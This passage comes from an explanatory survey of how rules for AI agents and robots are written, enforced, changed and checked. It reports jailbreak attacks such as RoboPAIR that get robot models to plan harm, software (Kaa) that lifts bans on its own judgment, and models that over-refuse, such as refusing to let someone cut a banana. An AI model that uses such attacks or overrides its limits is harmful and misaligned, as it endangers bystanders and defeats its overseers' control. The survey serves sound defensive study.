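| 128 rules based on science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 128 rules based on images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

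The headline result of 84.3% is the average in the last row. Under normal conditions, that constitution improved agreement by only about four points. The comparison is also uneven, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a given rule. A short appeal to the conduct of a good person did slightly better than the constitution.

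Long, specific constitutions helped much more under the adversary prompt. A model whose sense of good and bad is reversed can still apply a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area", because the rule doesn't mention goodness. But the adversary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep obeying the constitution, which a real attacker is unlikely to include. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much guidance a constitution contains than of how well it resists attack.

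The best-scoring constitution is 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people review and edit a constitution before a robot uses it, but few operators could review that much text or predict the effect of changing one line. The science-fiction rules are about a seventeenth as long and scored less than three points lower on average, so an operator might sensibly prefer them.

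Even a clear rule can be misapplied. During a live trial, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. An operator could add an exception for food, but would first have to discover that the model classified bananas as fragile. In KAoS, by contrast, an operator could check the ontology to see what counts as fragile.

Sermanet and colleagues also propose a separate "safety brain" that would check commands before they reach the robot's body. They had not built one, but they tested the idea on seven dangerous driving commands that attackers had obtained from a model. A second model rejected all seven with some constitutions, and also with no constitution if it reasoned step by step and the prompt reminded it that the scene was real. The separate check may have mattered more than the written rules, though seven commands are too few to settle the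 question.

### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model to interpret rules and a formal checker to enforce them. The researchers gave it three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

As the robot explores, it builds a map of the places and objects around it. RoboGuard's language model reads the map and the three rules, and writes restrictions for that particular setting. Suppose the map shows a person in region 2 and a collision there is possible. The model could write:

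G ¬goto(region_2)

G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to region 2. RoboGuard combines all the restrictions into one formula, and the checker compares the robot's proposed plan with it action by action. If the plan satisfies the formula, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard makes the robot follow the formula. The language model that writes the restrictions never receives the user's instructions, so an attacker can't use them to make it drop a rule.

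Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They worded each request in ten ways and tried each wording in three simulated settings, for 210 trials per type of attack. GPT-4o planned the robot's actions. The strongest attack, RoboPAIR, is a program that rewrites a request until the robot's model complies.

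| Attack | Harmful plans without RoboGuard | Harmful plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with full view of RoboGuard and the map | – | 5.2% |

In trials with a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. There were only 35 harmful requests, so the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be several per cent. The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks, but these involved finding objects and inspecting safe areas, so they are little evidence of how often RoboGuard would interfere with legitimate work near a hazard.

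Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checker never passes a plan that violates the formula. The remaining failures came from the formula, for example when the language model did not recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When they stopped the model from reasoning step by step, attacks succeeded in 12.8% of office-building trials, up from 4.3%.

The map is the other weak point. In one physical trial, a user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a restriction and blocked the collision. If the camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have written the restriction. Ravichandran and colleagues also note that this kind of logic may be unsuitable where safety depends on the dynamics of movement, such as how fast a vehicle can brake.

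### Limits of the robot's own body

Some rules concern what a particular machine can do safely. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models apply such rules. One instruction states that each arm can carry 10 kg, that the robot must use both arms for objects of 10 to 20 kg, and that it can't lift anything heavier. The model must then look at a picture and point to the objects that meet these limits.

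On 164 such pictures, the models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They made the most mistakes about what a gripper could hold. The same test suite, ASIMOV-2.0, has 319 written scenarios based on hospital reports, for which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. A model can therefore identify dangers well from text and still fail to apply a written limit to a picture. The models were also worse at recognising risks in the suite's 287 videos than in text. These models date from 2025, and Google DeepMind has since described its Gemini Robotics ER 2 as its safest robotics model on this suite, according to IT Brief UK.

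Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 pictures with limits, teaching it to list every object and mark whether each one met the limit. It then broke fewer limits than any other model they tested. The model learned to apply whatever limit the prompt contained rather than a particular weight limit, so an operator could still edit the number.

A sensor offers stronger protection for weight limits. A robot can measure the load on its arm, and ordinary software can stop the lift above 20 kg regardless of the model's estimate of the object's weight. But a sensor can't predict that an oddly balanced tool will twist out of the gripper.

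Earlier tests found a similar gap between recognising a hazard and acting on it. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), robots in the simulated homes of SafeAgentBench refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. On another benchmark, IS-Bench, models prompted to reason about safety were safer but completed fewer tasks.

### Newer tests and the guarantee they lack

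Google DeepMind introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks a person when it should, according to the newsletter *gemini robotics er 2 explained*. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, argues that such a test doesn't determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site. A hospital and a factory could buy the same robot with the same score but need opposite rules about working near people. Each would still have to write its own policy and find a way to enforce it.

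In November 2026 Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark that tests resistance to attacks like RoboPAIR. The company reported 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). If each attack had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

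Few tests measure what happens when a robot moves. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two exceptions. RoboRisk measures harm during a robot's actions, in simulation and on a physical arm, and OopsieVerse calculates damage in simulators from contact forces, temperature changes and spilled liquids. In one of the survey's comparisons, only five of 41 works were safety guardrails.

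Engineers hold safety-critical machines to a far stricter standard than these scores could establish. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the requirement at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and argues that AI components alone can't currently guarantee it. A robot that runs continuously and fails once a year has a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is about ten thousand times too high.

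Google DeepMind designs its robotics models to stop work when they detect a person entering the robot's operating area, but it warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory that needs a guaranteed stop has to install a system that doesn't depend on the model, such as a certified sensor that cuts power to the motors when someone crosses a line.

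## Changing rules and settling conflicts while agents run

People can quickly write a change to an external rule while agents run, but they also have to reconcile it with the existing rules, get it to every component that enforces rules, and deal with work that agents have already begun. Suppose a company forbids its agents to export regulated datasets. A research project wants its agents to send a regulated clinical trial dataset to a partner university, so an administrator adds a permission.

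### One edit, from draft to record

In KAoS, the administrator would draft the permission in a graphical editor that queries the ontology at each step. After the administrator picks "export", the editor offers only the details an export can have. A theorem prover then compares the new rule with those in force. When Uszok and colleagues tried this on a 1.2 GHz computer in 2003, committing a policy and resolving its conflicts took a fraction of a second. Loading each new policy into the prover took about ten times longer, for reasons they did not fully understand.

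This check only compares rules with each other. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for company agents, proposes also checking decisions by running stored test cases through the new rules before activation and listing the cases that are newly allowed, denied or sent for review. Here the list should contain only exports of the trial dataset by the project's agents. Administrators can also start a rule in shadow mode, where the engine records the rule's decisions without acting on them. Unlike Cedar's solver, stored cases reveal only the effects they cover.

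KAoS then sends the permission to the Guards, the components that check actions locally. In *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for mixed fleets of agents, a new rule takes effect once an administrator installs it in a central store, without any change to an agent's code, model or prompt. This works only if the system checks the current rules at every action, as American and allied security agencies recommend in an advisory that Joshi and colleagues cite. An agent that loads its rules only at startup could keep following outdated rules until it restarts.

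Finally, the system records which version of the rules applied to each decision. In VeriWeave's design, when an auditor replays an old request, the system applies the rules in force at the time, while live requests use the current ones. If the company repeals the permission on Friday, Thursday's export still appears as authorised.

### Stale copies and unfinished work

A Guard that loses contact with the central store keeps enforcing its local copy of the rules. Uszok and colleagues considered this an advantage, since at worst the Guard temporarily misses changes. The harm depends on which change it misses. If it misses a new permission, an agent waits unnecessarily. But if the company has withdrawn permission to export because the partner university leaked data, the agents keep exporting. The company could make permissions expire unless the central store renews them, but a network failure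 would then stop legitimate exports too.

An agent's plan can also be out of date. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) reports tests in which the policy changed while teams of agents worked. In one comparison, the current policy authorised an action in 120 of 240 trials. Agents that reread the policy supplied the authorised action in all 120, while agents that kept a proposal made under the old policy never did. In a separate set of trials, a version check removed the wrong actions but accepted only 83 of 120 authorised ones. The check tests a proposal's version and history as well as its content, so a permitted action can fail it. A successful update therefore requires both blocking stale actions and having agents find out what the current policy allows.

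Rules or facts can change after an agent approves an action but before the action is carried out. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague. It approves one at $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when given, but the payment would now exceed the agent's limit. The same would happen if the company lowered the limit to $4,000 between approval and payment. The paper proposes a controller that checks again before each action and after any relevant change.

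An export that has already started is harder to deal with. *HGC* (2026), a proposed set of requirements for organisations that switch between agent providers, requires every cancellation or revocation to define its effect on actions that are pending, admitted or in progress. It also forbids treating missing evidence as proof that an action had no effect. So if the connection breaks halfway through an export, the company has to assume some data may have left.

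### Repealing a rule that has already had effects

Suppose the permission also requires agents to report each export to the data protection officer within 30 days. An agent exports the dataset on Monday, and the administrator deletes the permission on Wednesday. Whether the agent must still report the export depends on what the deletion means.

Lawyers distinguish two ways of removing a rule, which Governatori and Rotolo tried to express in logic in *Changing Legal Systems* (2008). Abrogation removes a rule from now on and generally preserves the effects it has already had. Annulment removes the rule and all its effects, including past ones. If the company abrogates the permission, Monday's export remains authorised and the report remains due. If it annuls the permission, perhaps because the administrator had no authority to issue it, the export counts as unauthorised. Neither option recovers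 the exported data. Annulment also removes the duty to report, because the permission created that duty, even though the officer now has more reason to hear about the export. The company would therefore need a separate duty to report unauthorised exports.

If a policy engine works out duties from its current rules, deleting a rule also cancels any duties already created under it, even if nobody intended that. AgenticRei instead records a duty and its deadline before the agent receives the result of the action, so the duty can remain in force after the rule is deleted.

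Some repeals have to end a rule's direct effect while preserving an indirect one. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, a 2006 rule classes people with incomes below 5,000 euros as needy, and another rule gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 lawmakers repeal the first rule, lower the limit to 3,000 euros and give needy people medical aid. Someone who earns 4,000 euros might reasonably keep the housing but should not get medical aid through the old classification.

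This is difficult to express as an operation on a set of rules. Let A stand for a low income, B for being needy and C for a right to housing:

r1: A ⇒ B  r2: B ⇒ C  r3: A ⇒ C

If a program annuls r1 by cancelling B and everything that follows from B, it also cancels C, even though r3 supports C independently. Deleting only r1 avoids this mistake. But B and C may have to remain after an abrogation, and deleting r1 removes both in a system that contains only r1 and r2.

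Governatori and Rotolo concluded that a system needs two timelines, one for successive versions of the rules and another, within each version, for when each rule applies. An auditor can then check whether Monday's export was permitted under Monday's rules, and also under the rules as they stand after Wednesday's annulment. In a companion paper, they added time to their logic.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes numbering policy versions and rejecting any version below a set minimum. To undo a faulty edit in version 12, administrators republish the text of version 11 as version 13 and revoke the access tokens that agents received under version 12. They never restore version 11 under its old number, because that would require lowering the minimum, which could readmit tokens that the company had revoked.

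### Kinds of conflict and how a reasoner finds them

The project's rule permits the same export that the company's rule forbids. KAoS detects this kind of contradiction and two others, in which one rule requires an action and another either forbids the action or waives the requirement.

Some conflicts can't be found by checking whether rules contradict each other. Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, describe two policies that let the same manager sign cheques and approve payments. Both are permissions, so they don't contradict each other, but together they break the principle that no single person should control both steps. A program can detect this conflict only if somebody has written the principle down as a rule.

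Other conflicts depend on events. An agent may join a second group whose rules differ from the first group's, or an emergency may trigger a duty to enter an area closed that day. Several duties may together need more network capacity than exists. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, research on allocating scarce resources in such cases was preliminary.

To find a contradiction between the ban and the permission, KAoS compares the classes of action they control. Let F be the class of exports of regulated datasets by agents, and P the class of exports of the trial dataset by the project's agents. The rules conflict unless the reasoner can establish that

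F ⊓ P ⊑ ⊥

where ⊓ means the overlap of two classes and ⊥ is the empty class. The project's agents are agents and the trial dataset is regulated, so the overlap isn't empty. The reasoner finds this before anyone attempts an export. It can also raise false alarms. Nobody may ever class a dataset as both regulated and public, but unless the ontology rules this out, the reasoner has to allow for an overlap. Lupu and Sloman considered it neither possible nor desirable to prevent groups from overlapping. Their approach is to ignore overlaps that a precedence relationship already settles, so that users have fewer conflicts to resolve.

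Once KAoS knows which rule takes precedence, it trims the other one. Suppose the permission wins. The ban covers a set of agents A and a set of datasets D, and the permission covers the smaller sets A′ and D′. What remains of the ban is

(A \ A′) × D  and  A′ × (D \ D′)

where \ means "without" and × pairs each agent with each dataset. The first part forbids agents outside the project to export any regulated dataset. The second forbids the project's agents to export any regulated dataset except the trial data. If the ban wins instead, nothing remains of the permission, because the ban covers all of it. KAoS keeps a link to the original rule so that it can restore it later. Without that link, repealing the permission would leave a gap in the ban where the permission had been.

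### Deciding which rule wins

Joshi and colleagues describe a similar dispute over exports, with a third rule that permits export in response to a subpoena. A subpoena usually demands disclosure, so suppose that a court requires the company to send it the trial dataset. The company now has a ban, a permission and a duty. It wants the court to get the data and, after some thought, does not want the partner university to get it. It can reach this result in several ways:

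| Method | What the company writes | Who can change the result later |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric priorities | Court duty 20, ban 10, project permission 5 | Anyone who may set a rule's number |
| Logical precedence | Rules from court orders outrank company rules, which outrank project rules | Whoever ranks the sources |
| Combining algorithms | A group in which any denial wins, inside a larger group in which a court-order permission wins | Anyone who may add a rule to the court-order group |
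| Forbid overrides permit | An exception for court orders inside the ban, and a permission to match | Whoever controls the ban |
| Named meta-policies | A rule that the court-order permission outranks the ban, and another that the ban outranks the project's permission | Whoever has authority over those priority rules |

KAoS originally used numeric priorities to settle conflicts between rules. A project administrator could reverse the company's decision by changing a rule's priority from 5 to 11, without giving a reason. When two rules had the same priority, the newer one won, so correcting a spelling mistake in the older rule could make it count as newer and win. Bradshaw and colleagues found that people may have difficulty choosing meaningful numbers and keeping track of how they relate, especially when combining many policies from different sources.

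They therefore added logical precedence, which lets an administrator state the reason for a ranking. For example, a domain administrator's rules can outrank users' rules, or a rule about one directory can outrank a rule about the whole disk. These reasons can conflict. Ranking by authority puts the company's ban above the project's permission, while ranking by specificity reverses the order. The company has to decide which reason comes first, but people can discuss that more sensibly than priority numbers such as 5 and 11.

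XACML's combining algorithms merge the decisions of all the rules in a group. They are easy to apply to large collections, but they don't distinguish between individual rules. For example, if a group for court orders takes precedence over a ban, any permission that someone files in that group will override the ban, whatever the permission is about.

In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission. Nobody can weaken a prohibition by adding a permission elsewhere, so a reviewer can find every exception in the text of the prohibition itself. However, whoever controls the prohibition has to edit it for each new exception, which may be slow in an organisation with hundreds of projects.

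AgenticRei's meta-policies rank one specific rule above another. In Joshi and colleagues' version, an agent may export regulated data if it presents a credential from the compliance authority named in the policy, and a separate priority rule places this permission above the ban. An audit record can refer to the priority rule by name, and a higher authority can control who edits it. Joshi and colleagues write that simpler engines can't express this policy, but a Cedar author could produce the same decisions by adding an exception to the ban that checks who issued the credential. Cedar does lack a separate priority rule with its own owner. Ranking rules in pairs can also create cycles. If later edits place the project's permission above the court order, each of the three rules loses to another. Governatori and Rotolo's logic forbids such cycles.

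None of these methods sends anything to the court. If no agent asks to export the dataset, the subpoena goes unanswered, so the company still has to assign the duty to someone and track its deadline.

### Software that lifts a limit

The administrator may be unavailable when a conflict arises. Bradshaw's group built a component called Kaa (KAoS adjustable autonomy) to change permissions and duties when the current rules have led or will probably lead to failure, or when no competent and authorised person is available.

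Johnson and colleagues demonstrated two uses of Kaa with security robots. In the first, an operator had closed an area to the robots. When Kaa detected a fire there, it used its own assessment of the situation to override the ban once and let in the robots that could help. In the second, operators wrote a set of permissions in advance for each American homeland security threat level, and Kaa switched between the sets as the level moved from green to yellow to red.

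Kaa compares the expected utility of each possible adjustment with that of leaving things as they are. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. As a simplified case, let p be the probability that there really is a fire, b the benefit of sending robots to a real fire, and c the cost of letting them into the closed area. Kaa should lift the ban if

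p × b > c

With b = 100 and c = 5, a 6% chance of fire is enough for Kaa to lift the ban on entering the area. If the area contains explosives and c is 90, the chance has to exceed 90%. How strict the ban is therefore depends on these values, and an operator who reads only the words "do not enter" can't work out when Kaa will lift it.

The ban still restricts the robots, which can't lift it themselves, and Kaa is supposed to respect absolute security limits that administrators set. But anyone who can set off a false fire alarm may be able to open the area. A written exception for fires has the same weakness, although people can read it in advance and check it for conflicts. Johnson and colleagues reported one successful override and no count of wrong ones, so their demonstration doesn't show how often Kaa would open an area that should have stayed closed. An operator could limit the risk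 by listing which bans Kaa may lift, for how long and for which robots. The list should leave out any ban that must hold even during a fire.

### Who may change the rules

Johnson and colleagues recommended that operators give robots more freedom as their trust in them grows. Joshi and colleagues describe how this can go wrong in finance, a problem they call authority creep. A bank introduces an agent that only advises its staff. Over time, people drop some of the confirmations it needs and raise the amounts it can handle alone. Each step is small, but eventually the agent has the authority of a high-risk system while the bank still supervises it as a cautious trial. Separate teams are responsible for the model, the infrastructure and the policy, and if a customer later challenges a payment, none of them can establish who authorised it.

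The proposed remedy is to make the agent's limit part of the policy. For example, a payments agent may carry out a high-value payment only with a credential from the treasury authority named in the policy, and must then file a report with the American financial crime agency within 15 days. A dispensation waives the report for certain exempt customers. Raising the limit would then be a policy change that needs authorisation and leaves a record.

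The published rules don't quite achieve this, because they don't specify an amount. They refer to a class called "high-value transaction", and the component that intercepts the agent's actions labels each payment before the engine checks it. If that component's code sets the threshold at $10,000, a programmer could raise it to $50,000 without changing the policy. To govern the limit as intended, the bank would have to put the amount in the policy and pass each payment's size to the engine.

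The bank may also want its branches to write their own rules. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem how to let a lower authority extend a higher authority's rules without overriding them. Letting branches add only prohibitions doesn't solve it, because a branch that forbids all exports would block a duty to answer a subpoena. Letting them add permissions only where head office has no prohibition doesn't solve it either, because when actions are refused by default, head office may have blocked an action simply by not permitting it. A branch could also waive a duty, or reclassify a dataset so that a central rule no longer covers it. A workable protocol would have to check how a branch's edit affects duties, waivers and the ontology as well as permissions.

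This matters because whoever edits the policy controls every agent under it. If the rules were hard-coded, an attacker who wanted the company's agents to export everything would have to alter each program, but with an external policy one edit might be enough, and it would take effect within seconds.

One reply is to divide the power to edit the rules. In the AAM/5C model, one person drafts any change that gives agents more freedom, and two others must sign it before it takes effect. Either signer can restrict agents immediately and notify people afterwards, but only through controls already in the signed policy. The stated justification for this difference is that refusing an action creates no new security risk. That is reasonable for data exports, but less so for an agent that orders a hospital's medicines, because one person could do serious harm by stopping it. Requiring two signatures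 also doesn't prevent authority creep if the signers compare each new limit only with the previous one. They could instead compare it with the limit in force when the company last assessed the agent's risks.

Version records help people find out who made a bad edit and which decisions it affected, but only after the damage is done. AgenticRei logs the policy version with each decision. It also logs the names of the facts used but not their values, so an investigator can't fully reproduce the decision. New entries don't overwrite old ones, but the log has no way to reveal tampering.

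Agents should have no way to edit the policy. KAoS treats approving a policy as an action subject to policy, so administrators can reserve it for particular people and components. The same restriction has to cover the ontology, the priority rules and any code that labels actions, since a change to any of these can alter a verdict. A company might still let an agent draft edits for people to approve, but its protection then depends on whether those people understand the edits.

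## Writing rules correctly and reading what they say

People often call external policies transparent, which can mean that a person can read a rule, predict which actions the whole set of rules will allow, or predict what the agent will do within those limits. Suppose a rule lets a customer-service agent e-mail customers about their orders. A manager can read that rule in seconds. To predict whether the agent may e-mail someone who has closed their account, the manager also has to know the other rules, their priorities and who counts as a customer. Even then, the manager can't tell how many e-mails the agent will send or whether they will be helpful.

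An external policy can help people read the rules and predict verdicts, but it can make the agent's choices predictable only if it leaves the agent one option. Palumbo and colleagues tested three models under the same airline policy, and the models succeeded at different rates, a difference nobody could have predicted from the rules.

### Readable and enforceable

*Requirements for a Policy-Enforceable Agent Architecture* (Breaux and Niehaus, 2005) sets out what a policy system would need before agents could handle medical and financial records under American privacy law. It calls for a policy language that is both "human-readable and machine-enforceable". KAoS and Rei did not meet this requirement because people without technical training can't work with their underlying logic.

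They also wanted each detailed rule to link to the general rule that justifies it. In their example, a rule that all systems must be secure leads to a rule that they must encrypt communication, which leads to a rule that they must use SSL, an encryption protocol. TLS has since replaced SSL, so the last rule is still readable but requires an obsolete protocol. An editor who follows the link back to the encryption rule can see that the replacement must also encrypt communication.

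If no rule covers an event, Breaux and Niehaus's design refers it to a person, who writes a new rule. They expected these referrals to become rarer as rules accumulated. But the rule set will probably become harder to predict, since each new rule or exception can interact with the others. They described two scenarios rather than a working system. They expected agents to keep choosing for themselves among the actions the rules permit.

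*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a current version of the idea. A Policy Card is a structured file that accompanies one agent. It lists what the agent may and may not do, its obligations, the evidence it must keep, and how its rules relate to frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. One example on the *Policy Cards* website lets a hospital assistant collect symptoms and rank cases by urgency, but forbids it to diagnose or prescribe.

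Software can check that a card is well formed, but a well-formed card can still be vague. For example, an assistant that moves a patient with chest pain to the top of the list is arguably starting to diagnose, and a validator cannot determine whether the card allows that. According to the website, the agent itself checks each intended action against the card. If the agent is a language model, the card works like a rule in a prompt unless the company also connects the card to an enforcement point. Mavračić's design allows this connection. The project sells workshops, and its website contains no measurements of how well people or agents understand the cards.

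### Who writes the rules now

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. Fourteen of the products let people write policies, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, and 16 let people set boundaries such as permitted folders. None relies on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe.

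End users mostly write rules in prose, such as the instruction files for Claude Code and Cursor, and the agent's own model enforces them. Developers and administrators write configuration files or code, which a deterministic engine usually enforces. Wang, Li and Tian conclude that end users get the least reliable enforcement by default and can't get anything better without becoming developers.

Of the four kinds of end-user policy found in products, software enforces two deterministically: Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission flags in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. But those can express only simple rules about named commands and tools. A user who wants the agent to leave alone any customer with an open complaint still has to write that rule in prose, with no guarantee that the agent will follow it.

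Research prototypes don't solve the problem, since none of the systems in the 13 papers on policy writing is designed for end users to write the rules. In four of the papers, a language model drafts the rules, but no product in the survey worked this way. The survey relies on public documentation, so some products may have mechanisms that their makers haven't described.

### From a sentence to a formal rule

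If a model could reliably turn users' prose into formal rules, users would get dependable enforcement without learning a policy language. The translator, whether a model or a programmer, has to choose a vocabulary, interpret each sentence and decide what happens in cases the text doesn't cover.

*AutoCedar* follows this process for a musician who shares an album through an app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, and fans may stream released tracks. If the translator gives each user a role and checks for the role "band member", the rule looks correct but lets a member of any band download the album. No later check can reveal the mistake, because every check uses the same vocabulary. The vocabulary must therefore record which band made the album and who belongs to that band.

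The sentences are ambiguous too. "The producer may also download any track" probably means that the producer doesn't have to be in the band, but it could mean that only a band member who is also the producer may download. "Any track" seems to include tracks under embargo, but another sentence excludes them. The musician does settle the unstated cases by including a sentence that refuses every request not described. Without it, nobody could tell whether the musician had meant to refuse a journalist or had forgotten about journalists. When the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar therefore prompts a reviewer to say whether it is.

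Models also drop conditions. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes translations that turn "the assigned nurse" into anyone with the nurse role, or leave out phrases such as "for their team". Both changes give more people access than the policy's author intended.

Other rules are too strict. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for a household robot. o1 turned a vague guideline against unsafe pouring of liquids into a ban on all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. But another of its rules didn't cover the danger of putting a kettle full of wine on a stove.

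### How often models translate correctly

Measured accuracy depends heavily on what researchers count as correct. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tests models on help-desk requests to change someone's access. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests translation into NGAC, an American government standard that stores a policy as a graph.

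| Source | What the models translated | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NLAC* | Help-desk requests | The expected interpretation | 24.2% to 96.9%, depending on the model |
| *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies* | 714 sentences into NGAC | An exact match with the annotation | 30% to 64% |
| *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies* | The same sentences | Faithful to the sentence | 95.7% |
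| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | 372 requirements into Rego | The code compiles and passes style checks and automatic tests | 15.3% from one prompt, 50.3% from a pipeline |
| *AutoCedar* | 200 sets of requirements into Cedar | Permits exactly the same requests as a reference policy | 66.0% directly, 89.0% with AutoCedar |

The same NGAC translations can score 30% or 95.7% depending on how they are scored, presumably because most sentences have more than one correct formal version. The 15.3% is misleading in another way, because it counts missing rules as failures alongside wrong ones, and missing rules are easier to notice. From a single prompt, the model returned code for only 77 of the 372 requirements. On those 77, 74.0% of its policies passed, compared with 90.9% for the pipeline, which first splits each sentence into parts such as the actor, the action and the conditions.

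Passing the tests doesn't show that a rule means the same thing as the original sentence. The pipeline builds its tests from the same extracted parts as its code, so a condition lost during extraction will usually be missing from the tests too. It compares the code with the original sentence only for conditions about who owns a record or what status the record has, such as "pending". Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy accept that their measure falls short of checking intent, and they plan to generate the tests independently.

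They also count it as an error when a sentence forbids something and the model writes only a general rule to refuse by default. Without the pipeline, this happened in five of eight cases. The default still blocks the action, so the error does harm only if another rule permits the action or someone later adds one that does.

A separate test of AutoCedar used 316 access requests based on requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's policies decided 268 of them correctly, compared with 109 for policies that the same model wrote directly. Of AutoCedar's 48 failures, 46 were requests that its vocabulary couldn't express.

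Wang, Li and Tian cite a different figure, AgentSpec's recall of 70.96%, and infer that nearly 30% of the necessary constraints were missing. The experiment doesn't support this inference, because nobody compared the rules with a full list of necessary ones. The figure comes from test scenarios for the household robot, for which o1 wrote ten rules from ten guidelines. It is also unclear what the figure measures. Recall normally means the share of dangerous cases that the rules catch, but Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that the same rules stopped 95.56% of the risky cases, a number they elsewhere call precision. The share of dangerous actions that got through could therefore be about 4% or about 29%.

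Their results for other agents are easier to interpret. The rules o1 wrote caught 87.26% of risky program code but often missed sensitive files that weren't in the examples it had received. In driving, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while manually implemented rules did so in all eight. One of o1's rules applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

Newer models probably translate clear sentences better than models such as o1. *NLAC* found that several models were already nearly perfect on simple requests but became less accurate as the wording became more abstract. But no model can supply a decision that the rule's author never made, such as whether the producer's assistant may download the album.

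### A small policy with a gap

Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, describes checks that find this kind of omission. They work on AOPL, the language in which Tummala and Inclezan wrote their traffic rules. The example is a military policy with four statements:

1. An officer may not command a mission that they authorised.
2. A colonel may command a mission that they authorised.
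3. An observer may never authorise a mission.
4. An officer must command a mission if their superior orders it.

Three of these concern taking command. With slightly simplified names, a literal translation is:

```
¬permitted(command(C, M)) if authorised(C, M)
permitted(command(C, M)) if colonel(C)
obl(command(C, M)) if ordered_by_superior(C, M)
```

Applying these rules to every combination of rank, authorisation and orders gives the following results, where "captain" stands for any officer below colonel:

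| Who would take command | Without an order | With a superior's order |
|---|---|---|
| A captain, of a mission somebody else authorised | No rule applies | Required, but no rule permits it |
| A captain, of a mission the captain authorised | Forbidden | Required and forbidden |
| A colonel, of a mission somebody else authorised | Permitted | Required and permitted |
| A colonel, of a mission the colonel authorised | Permitted and forbidden | Required, permitted and forbidden |

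No rule permits a captain to command a mission that somebody else authorised, which is the most ordinary case. A human reader would assume the permission, because statement 1 makes sense only if officers may normally take command. But if the default is to refuse, no captain could ever command a mission. Inclezan's check reports that the first rule doesn't apply because the captain didn't authorise the mission, and that the second doesn't apply because the captain isn't a colonel. The rules' author can then add the missing permission.

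For a colonel who authorised the mission, the policy contradicts itself. With AOPL's original translation, the solver then finds no answer. Inclezan's version turns each rule into an object that the solver can reason about and attaches the rule's English statement, so the solver can report which two statements conflict and in what circumstances.

Gelfond and Lobo, who devised the first three statements, removed the contradiction by making statements 1 and 2 defeasible and giving the colonel's rule priority. Inclezan objects that an engineer who does this may know less about the subject than the policy's author, so the author should decide. If the author makes both rules defeasible but forgets to say which has priority, the policy becomes ambiguous, as the traffic rules would if their priority were left out.

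If the rules forbid a captain from commanding a mission they authorised, but a superior orders them to command it, the captain has a duty to do something forbidden. Inclezan ranks this as the most urgent kind of clash between duties and permissions. The least urgent is a duty to do something that no rule permits or forbids.

These checks all miss one error. Statement 2 covers only missions that the colonel authorised, but the formal rule lets a colonel command any mission. The table therefore contains a plain "permitted" for missions that somebody else authorised, a case the English statements don't cover. The checks don't report this extra permission because it contradicts nothing and fills a gap. Somebody has to compare the rule with the statement to find it.

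### Checking larger policies

Eight cases fit in a table, but a policy that depends on 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million cases. Inclezan's definitions apply to one action in one situation at a time, so someone writing a large policy has to choose which situations to examine. Test requests, like VeriWeave's stored cases, also cover one situation at a time.

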